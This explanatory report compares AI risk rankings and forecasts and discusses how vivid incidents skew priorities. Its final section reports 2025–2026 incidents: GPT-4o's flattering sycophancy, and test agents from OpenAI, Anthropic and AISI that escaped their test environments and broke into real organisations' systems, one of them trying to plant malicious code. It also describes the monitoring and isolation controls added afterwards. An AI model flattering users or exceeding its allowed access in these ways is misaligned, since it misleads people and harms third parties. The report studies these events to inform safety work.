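The top rankings depend on as few as three raters. If one of the three who rated CBRN evaluations had scored their tractability one point lower, the area would have dropped from second to fifth. If the rater who scored its importance 4 had scored it 5, it would have ranked first. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and they excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings. The sixth-ranked area had 16 raters, so its score is much better supported than those of the five above it.

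Multiplying two agreement scores also hides large differences in the size of the benefit. If one line of research would prevent a hundred times as many deaths as another, both would still get a 5 for importance from anyone who strongly agreed that each reduction in deaths was "significant".

The sample also creates a conflict of interest. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited researchers who were first authors on publications cited as examples of work in each area, then asked them whether another $10 million for the area would produce progress. These people know the subject best, but they might also receive the money. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

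The survey mainly supports spending more on evaluation in general. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the five areas with the closest agreement all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. The survey gives little guidance on how to divide the money among hazard domains, because the scores for CBRN and cyber evaluations are about one point apart, and deception shares an entry with persuasion, so loss of control and manipulation have a joint score.

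A low tractability rating may only mean that $10 million is too little. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A government with a larger budget and more time could reasonably rank it higher.

### Forecasts of biological risk and how they turned out

Some forecasts can be checked against events, which is hard to do with severity ratings. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe and extinction than the biorisk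 experts did. The exception was catastrophe from natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about what people might do with pathogens.

In a later Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. The generalists gave similar answers this time.

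The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with two safeguards in place: developers stopped people from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders.

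Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The overall median forecast was 12% for novices with only the internet and 27% for those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

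Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and all the forecasts concerned a single trial, so the results are only weak evidence for trusting superforecasters over specialists.

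In the two checks, people underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much they would help a novice with lab work. Someone who accepted the 1.5% forecast should have raised their estimate fivefold after o3's result. Yet the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed some months later still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The comparison is loose, because the panels differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that when the condition in a forecast comes true, experts may change their estimates less than they predicted.

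### What institutions put on their lists

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a list of five priority threats on 23 September 2026. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists them as cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Four of the five closely match domains that testers already recognise. Democratic instability includes personalised influence campaigns, so the list clearly covers manipulation.

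A tester would probably classify both misalignment and loss of meaningful human control as "loss of control", but they require different work. People can lose meaningful control even over a well-aligned model if it proposes strategies they can't evaluate and acts faster than they can respond. Tests of the model alone would miss much of this risk, because it also depends on the organisation using the model. The institute therefore wants research into ways of verifying whole systems, including the people and procedures around a model.

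NDTV's headline, *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, made the institute's warning sound more definite than it was by applying the five-year timeframe to the loss of control. In the passages NDTV quotes, the institute calls it a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge within five years, and says the loss of control depends on what institutions do then.

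Other institutions do less to rank the threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, covers risks from job losses to malicious use. It found that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are is limited for the vast majority of risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report concentrates on emerging risks from the most advanced systems and makes no specific policy recommendations. An official could use the report to identify a missing domain but would struggle to set a budget from it.

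*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges research mainly by type of work, such as assessing risks and building trustworthy systems. Loss of control is the only hazard domain with its own section in the chapter on risk assessment. Chinese scholars helped shape the first edition, whose planning committee included two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Singapore Consensus*). The Consensus is an agreement among researchers, so it does not show which tests the governments of China or Japan would pay for first.

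Several of these documents also share contributors. Yoshua Bengio led the international report and sat on the planning committee for the 2025 Singapore document. Stephen Casper of MIT helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore document and is an author of the MIT study. GovAI and SaferAI, which work on the European Commission's CBRN contract, reviewed the international report. Agreement among these lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

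The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used a different standard, calling cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk from advanced AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. Someone could agree and still think that biological weapons could do more damage later.

### Why the rankings differ

People who rank the threats differently may disagree about how probable a harm is, how severe it would be, how much AI would add to it, or whether it belongs on the list.

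Forecasters can differ widely even about the same event in the same year. When Parry and colleagues asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a gap of at least 200 times. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, so evidence from tests, along with discussion, can probably reduce such disagreement.

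The experts in the MIT study broadly agreed on typical severity, with median scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but they gave very different odds of catastrophe. They rated false information and weapons nearly the same on average severity but thought weapons much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A planner who wants to prevent the worst cases would therefore put weapons well ahead, though one who wants to reduce average harm could treat the two alike.

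Some apparent disputes about severity come from differing definitions. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but Saeri and colleagues note that one tournament defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Harm thresholds in company frameworks also vary, from about 50 deaths to thousands.

The virologists and the superforecasters differed on how much AI would add relative to the existing risk. The virologists' median forecasts implied that AI would raise novices' success rate from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' implied a rise from 8% to 16%. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but the virologists' figures imply an increase of a third and the superforecasters' a doubling. Someone who believes that 30% of novices can already do the work with a search engine has good reason to worry about who can buy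 genetic material, and less reason to make chatbots the priority.

Environmental harm is the clearest case of disagreement about which harms count. The MIT panel thought that, with mitigations in place, it was as likely to become catastrophic as weapons and cyberattacks. Yet it is not among the Turing Institute's five threats or the main domains in developers' frameworks, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left sociotechnical research out of their survey. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a similar pattern in policy, where security risks often get immediate attention while concerns such as fairness and effects on workers are put off. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what testers are responsible for.

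Secret information may explain some of the emphasis on cyber. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had earlier warned that models that could enable highly sophisticated attacks could be months away. Intelligence agencies can learn about intrusions and foreign plans that academic panels never hear of. UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) states that the British government drew on such assessments for its first published report on frontier AI. However, a cybersecurity agency would warn mainly about cyberattacks whatever the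 intelligence showed about biology or propaganda, so outsiders can't tell how much of the emphasis comes from evidence rather than the agency's job.

Commercial interest could affect which tests developers value. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate what its model can do in order to meet regulatory standards. This would give companies a reason to spend too little on finding hidden abilities, although O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the problem. The MIT study reports its answers only in aggregate, so it can't show whether company employees rated the risks differently from everyone else.

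### What a ranking can justify

If several surveys rank a domain highly, there is good reason to ask why a test programme leaves it out. Manipulation is the strongest case. Influence campaigns or related harms appear among the MIT panel's main concerns, on the Turing Institute's list and in the Cambridge report, yet few tests of manipulation have been published. The surveys don't show that existing methods could measure manipulation well, but they support funding research to find out.

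A ranking of risks by size is a poor guide to how many tests each one should get. Saeri and colleagues say that they measured perceived danger and did not ask how easily anyone could reduce it. Two of the five risks their panel rated most severe, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, depend on how companies and states behave, so no test of a model before release would measure them. A regulator who divided a testing budget in proportion to the panel's ratings would assign a good part of it to tests that nobody could run.

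The same problem arises among risks that can be tested. Suppose experts rank cyberattack above manipulation, and a developer has already concluded that its model meets the highest cyber threshold. Another cyber test of the same kind probably wouldn't change the safeguards, but a first serious test of manipulation might, even if manipulation is the smaller risk.

Conditional forecasts come closer to measuring a test's usefulness because they show how people think a particular result would change their view. Parry and colleagues had forecasters imagine a repeat of the novice trial with newer models. If 25% of the people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, the median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The actual trial lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%. These answers suggest that a second trial could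 raise concern much more than the first one reduced it. Comparable forecasts for cyber, manipulation and loss of control would let a funder compare how much a test in each domain might change people's views. The surveys here include such questions only for biology.

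## Vivid events and risk priorities in other fields

People may rank risks differently shortly after a disaster than before it. This may be because they learned something from the event, or simply because it is easy to remember. Psychologists and economists have tried to separate these explanations since the 1970s, mostly by studying the public. There is less evidence about organisations with budgets, but one American regulator compared its priorities with its staff's judgement of the risks.

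### Memory as a guide to frequency

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one of their ten studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but people find it easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 chose first place for most of the letters. Offering money for accuracy in a variant of the study made no difference. In another study, people listened to 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the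 other. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

None of these experiments involved a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman discussed disasters only in their closing section, where they suggested, without testing it, that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes an accident seem more likely. They also quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they should worry about. Such a manager is ready for a repeat of the last flood but not for a larger one, which is a different error from overreacting. A tester who modelled every new test on the latest incident would have the same problem.

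### Estimates of causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same effect in judgements of real dangers. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students answered that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

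In a later experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Beyond that pattern, their estimates were relatively high for dramatic causes such as homicide, floods and tornadoes, and relatively low for less dramatic ones such as diabetes, asthma and stroke. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage had influenced the estimates. They checked 184 days of a local newspaper and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide caused more deaths.

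Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group how publicity and memorable cases distort judgement and asked them to resist these effects, but this group did no better than people who had heard nothing. In a second attempt, participants saw earlier wrong answers and tried to correct them. About 54% of the answers from people who had received the explanation were improvements, compared with 52% from those who had not. Warning a budget committee about vivid incidents would therefore probably achieve little.

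Textbooks often cite the 1978 study as proof that news coverage distorts people's picture of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, found that the evidence for this is weak. He reanalysed the original data together with the only two replications he could find that measured both media coverage and people's estimates. One was German and one Swiss, and he had co-written both. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in all three countries, but people overestimated those causes only in the original American data. The combined data favoured the hypothesis of no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about seven to one. People's estimates followed the number of cases they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

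Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors in the size of their estimates. His three samples were also small, with between 45 and 85 people each. He accepts that coverage may affect how worried people are and what governments discuss. There is solid evidence that the news over-represents dramatic deaths, but it is doubtful whether this makes people misjudge how common those deaths are. No one in these studies had to divide a budget.

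### What people do after a flood

People can change what they do without changing their estimates of risk. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, Cai and Song (2015) had farmers play a game that simulated weather disasters and insurance. Playing it raised their purchases of real insurance by 46% but did not change how likely they thought a disaster was, so the simulated experience itself seems to have caused the increase. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong effect, and among those who got both, the probability mattered more. This is more encouraging than the failed warnings of 1978, since it suggests that giving people a relevant number can influence them about as much as an experience does, whereas a general caution cannot.

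The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from American flood insurance. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) tracks insurance purchases across the United States over 18 years, which included 643 floods large enough for the president to declare a disaster. Flood insurance is a good test because homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, and the federal government charges nearly the same price before and after a flood. Homeowners can also consult detailed flood-risk maps, and most communities have decades of flood records.

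The share of homeowners with insurance rose by up to 9% after a flood and then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the share from its level before the flood. The pattern repeated when a community had another flood. Insurance rose by similar amounts after more and less costly floods, so homeowners do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does.

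Insurance purchases followed the news more closely than flood risk. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, purchases rose by a third as much as in the flooded community, and the increase lasted six years. Within a market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two communities had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative.

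Gallagher simulated how much homeowners would have changed their expectations if they had used the whole record of floods since 1958. He assumed that each community's flood risk had stayed constant, so one more flood would add very little to fifty years of evidence. The simulation could not reproduce the rise and fall in purchases. A model in which people forget older floods or never knew about them fitted the purchases better.

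Availability could explain this result, and so could people moving house. Newcomers who know only the floods since they moved in have a short record, so they react strongly to the next flood. Insurance returned to its earlier level faster in communities with growing populations, and a model based on county migration rates could reproduce the pattern even if no individual forgot past floods. An organisation with high staff turnover could lose knowledge of past incidents in the same way.

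People can also use this kind of evidence well. Gallagher discusses an earlier study of a cluster of cancer cases, which found that residents' reactions were consistent with ordinary learning from all the available evidence. Those cases occurred within three years, whereas floods are spread over decades. Gallagher concludes that homeowners have more trouble using information from many years ago.

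The temporary rise in flood insurance coverage may have benefited homeowners. Economists generally think too few Americans have flood insurance, so a flood may have brought coverage closer to the right level for a few years. This is uncertain, because most homeowners pay premiums 30–40% higher than their expected losses. But an overreaction to new evidence can still correct earlier neglect.

### How concern spreads through institutions

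A regulator, unlike a homeowner, has specialists who can consult records. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein explained how vivid events could still shape a regulator's priorities through an availability cascade, a process in which people who keep hearing a belief come to accept it and repeat it to others.

Kuran and Sunstein describe two motives that drive a cascade. Some people adopt a belief because they assume that others who seem to hold it know something. Others doubt the belief but keep quiet or express agreement because disagreeing would hurt their social standing. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", can deliberately start a cascade by publicising the right case. Legislators, agencies and courts then respond to the pressure with rules and budgets that may outlast the public's concern.

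The second motive makes the theory compatible with Pachur's results. An agency's staff could all estimate a risk correctly and still shift money towards it, because no official wants to be seen arguing for less work on a risk that caused a disaster last month. Anonymous ratings, such as those in the 2025 survey of AI experts, remove much of this social pressure, but the first motive remains, because experts who see the group's answers can still assume that the majority knows better.

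The idea is easy to misuse, because anyone who disagrees with a public campaign can call it a cascade, even if the campaigners are right. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes benefit society. They propose giving civil servants better protection from public demands and creating a scientific database that anyone can consult. The database is uncontroversial, but protecting officials assumes that they know better than the public which risks deserve priority.

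One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around buried chemical waste, which became national news in 1978. Two years later, Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up abandoned waste sites. By the mid-1980s, handling hazardous waste was one of the main jobs of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### The EPA ranks its own work

In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. Separate groups ranked the problems by cancer risk, other effects on health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to crops and buildings. They had incomplete data and relied heavily on professional judgement. They did not combine the four sets of rankings into one list.

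EPA staff judged indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, stratospheric ozone loss and global warming to be relatively high risks that received relatively little of the agency's effort. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received a lot of effort, though staff rated their risks medium or low. The agency compared the rankings with opinion polls and found that its priorities were closer to public concern than to its staff's risk estimates.

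This does not prove that the public had misled the agency. Congress had written many of the EPA's priorities into law, and the EPA had no comparable power over the air inside people's homes. The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency had already spent heavily on it, and cutting that spending might bring the risk back. The groups also deliberately ignored how easily each risk could be reduced, so their rankings could not show where more spending would do the most good.

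Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study, objected to treating such gaps as public error. In *Perception of Risk*, a *Science* article also published in 1987, he argued that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do. He and his colleagues had found that students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet when the students and League members estimated deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. They ranked it high because they cared about the possibility of a catastrophe, and about whether people had chosen the risk, could control it and understood it. The EPA's staff had left out most of these considerations.

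Slovic's reply is convincing for differences in values, but not for factual mistakes. A democratic government should take into account that some people dread nuclear accidents more than car crashes, but anyone who thinks tornadoes kill more people than asthma is wrong. Values also tend to be fairly stable, so they can explain why a society always spends more on a risk than its death toll suggests, but they are a poor explanation for spending that jumps after an event and then gradually falls. Similarly, people could reasonably want more testing for loss of control than expected deaths alone would justify, as long as they still wanted it in a year without a vivid event.

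Later exercises took some of this into account. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, made up of outside scientists, reviewed the work in *Reducing Risk* (1990). The board supported setting priorities by risk and asked the agency to take ecological damage as seriously as harm to health. States and cities then ran their own comparisons, often with EPA support. Many put residents and interest groups on the committees alongside scientists, and some, including Vermont, added quality of life to the criteria. These exercises seem to have changed how officials discussed priorities more than they changed federal spending, much of which the law still tied to particular programmes.

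### How much one event should change an estimate

To say that a response was too large, one needs an idea of the right size. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how many serious incidents of a certain kind happen each year, and treats them as random events with a steady average rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a gamma distribution. The tester's prior belief then works like a record of *a* events in *b* years, which gives an estimate of *a*/*b*. After *k* more events in *t* more years, the estimate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*).

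If the tester's prior is equivalent to seeing one event in two years, the estimate starts at 0.5 events a year. One event in the next year raises it to (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67. A second tester also starts at 0.5 but has a tenth of the evidence, equivalent to 0.1 events in 0.2 years. The same event raises this tester's estimate to (0.1 + 1)/(0.2 + 1), or 0.92.

| Evidence behind the starting estimate | Start | After a year with one event | After one quiet year more | After two quiet years more |
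|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 events in 0.2 years | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 event in 2 years | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 25 events in 50 years | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

All three testers reasoned correctly from the same event, but the first raised the estimate by 83%, the second by 33% and the third by 2%. A large response therefore doesn't prove bias, because a careful person with little previous evidence would also respond strongly. The jump in insurance is suspicious because American homeowners had records more like those in the bottom row. Testers responding to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 had records closer to those in the top row.

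Estimates can also fall quickly for good reasons. After one quiet year, every tester's estimate in the table returns to 0.5, because one event in two years is the rate they all expected at the start. But a quiet year is evidence only if the danger had a chance to appear and someone would have noticed it. The formula also assumes a steady rate. When a technology changes quickly, older evidence becomes less relevant, so recent events justify larger reactions than the formula gives.

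Testing effort need not rise in proportion to the estimated rate. An incident that raises the estimate by a third could justify doubling the testing if testers also learned from it how to build a test nobody had thought of. If the cause is already clear, the incident might justify no extra testing, and the money would do more good spent on a repair.

### Four signs of skew

Here, skew means a change in effort that is better explained by an event's vividness than by the information the event provided. The research on floods, causes of death and regulation suggests four signs of skew, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

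1. **Effort moves further than the evidence.** The best comparison is with how the same organisation responded to equally strong evidence in a duller form, such as a bad test result that never reached the news. If the test result led to a memo and the incident led to a new department, vividness probably made the difference. A new test method or a sudden legal duty could also explain the gap.
2. **Effort fades without new evidence.** A successful repair is a good reason to do less, and so is a quiet period in which the danger could have appeared. Staff turnover and the end of news coverage are not. Flood insurance showed this sign, since purchases returned to their old level within about nine years while the official view of the risk hardly changed.
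3. **Effort drains equally exposed domains.** With a fixed budget, more work on one risk always means less on another, so a cut elsewhere is not suspicious in itself. It becomes suspicious when the event gave as much reason to worry about the domain that lost effort. As Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, points out, nobody can take precautions against everything, and precautions against one risk create others. A useful check is whether attention spread to the places with the same weakness or, as with television and floods, to the places that saw the same news.
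4. **Effort follows warnings that had been ignored.** If a specific, credible warning contained the same information a year earlier, the event added little except vividness. But an organisation that receives fifty warnings a year, most of them mistaken, does learn something when one comes true. Investigators should therefore judge the warning from documents written before the event, when nobody knew that it was right.

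The fourth sign is stronger evidence about the period before the event than about the response. An organisation that ignored a good warning was doing too little, and its late reaction may bring its effort to the right level, just as a flood may have led uninsured homeowners to buy the cover they already needed. In that case, it would be a mistake to cut the new effort because a vivid event prompted it.

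The first sign is the hardest for an outsider to check, because it depends on what the organisation believed beforehand. The outsider would need a dated estimate of the risk and some account of the evidence behind it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI developers' frameworks in 2025, and none contained such estimates.

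## What testers did after AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Developers publish no dated estimates of risk, so the best evidence of how they respond to an incident is a comparison of what they tested before and after it. This comparison is rough because companies announce new tests far more often than dropped ones, and because the models keep changing while developers respond.

### Flattery and emotional dependence in ChatGPT

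On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and approved of almost anything they proposed, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained why its checks had not stopped the update. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user response. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but neither had yet changed what it checked before a launch.

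Ten days before the update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. The two events are probably unrelated, since persuasion tests mostly measure how well a model argues for a position, while a sycophantic model gives up its position as soon as the user objects.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results looked good. More changes followed reports of self-harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. He died two weeks before the faulty April update, so the lawsuit concerned the model's ordinary behaviour.

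In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance on ChatGPT and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to the tests it runs before every release. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month. Many of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm. It is still a better reason for routine testing than any single lawsuit, because it shows how many people a model's harmful responses could reach at a dangerous moment.

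OpenAI was also under other pressure to make this change. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and questioned OpenAI and other companies. ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, so the same fault would have done more damage than a year earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these pressures contributed to the change.

Seventeen months after the faulty update, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra still included tests that used long simulated conversations about mental health. The British AI Security Institute also published a study in April 2026 of how the wording of a user's input affects sycophancy.

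### Cyber results before the July breach

Testers were already paying close attention to cyber risks before the 2026 incidents. AISI had built a set of cyber tests by the end of its first year. Anthropic started with 40 hacking challenges in February 2025, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

OpenAI's models' scores on such challenges then rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that coming models might reach its High threshold for cyber, and said it was preparing access controls, outside red-teaming and a programme for vetted users.

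In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In AISI's latest round, Mythos Preview completed both simulated networks. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

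Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. The Trump administration had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. After the announcement, it agreed with developers on voluntary testing by CAISI and considered making reviews mandatory, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

The administration was reacting to a developer's findings about a model, not to an attack. It had shown no such urgency in February over AISI's revised trend. The difference seems at least partly justified, because the trend suggested that a dangerous model would come at some point, and Anthropic was now reporting that it had one it considered too dangerous to release. The drama of the announcement may also have helped officials notice.

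### Why OpenAI changed its rules in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

OpenAI already monitored some of its models for dangerous behaviour, but not the one that escaped. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest: its employees' use of frontier models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Other runs in which models used tools could go unmonitored. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

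Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let them resume case by case. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

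By then OpenAI had a second reason to act. On the evening of 6 August, it had concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had no part in the breach.

OpenAI's first stoppage came before the Astra results, so the breach must have caused it. Astra's scores led to the extra testing of that model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time, and to the rule that staff must monitor it whenever it uses tools. The two-week pause and the new framework could have come from either the breach or the scores, and OpenAI cites both.

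Two events at OpenAI over the summer provide close to a fair test of the first sign of skew, a stronger response to vivid evidence than to dull evidence. The company dealt with a break-in and a set of test scores within weeks of each other, and responded to both with pauses, tighter isolation and more monitoring. This is some evidence that vividness did not inflate the response. However, the break-in came first, and people who had just dealt with it were probably readier to act on a worrying score.

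In June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI expanded testing, consulted outside experts and added security controls, though no incident had prompted it to do so. This suggests that OpenAI can respond to test results alone, but the steps it listed did not include a pause in training.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said the August changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. The test results support this, but any company would rather say it acted on foresight than on failure. In July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. Constantin reports that the company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. A less flattering explanation for the changes is that the framework's new owners wanted to rewrite it, as new owners of a policy often do.

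On 5 November OpenAI rated a new hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later OpenAI described procedures it had added since July, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A model must now also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

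It is less clear which hazard domain gained from this response. Most of the effort went into isolation, monitoring and alignment, which a tester would class under loss of control, even though the breach looks like a cyber incident. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI's later tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The breach therefore revealed little about what a criminal could do with ChatGPT, and much more about what a model may do inside the company with its safeguards off. A good part of the response was not testing. For example, cutting a computer cluster off from the internet makes later tests safer but does not measure anything about the model.

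### Incidents that interrupted testing

A simple account of availability predicts more testing after an incident. In the summer of 2026 the first effect was often less.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests for similar incidents, found signs of problems, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic attributed this mainly to a misconfigured test environment at an outside partner. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

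Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations after a brief pause. The external evaluations took longer to resume, but were running again by 31 August, the date of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so that pause lasted at most five and a half weeks. Partners who test models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep those models off the internet by default, check the isolation beforehand, state which systems are out of bounds and monitor each run in real time.

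AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run one cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents had acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case as an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no resulting harm.

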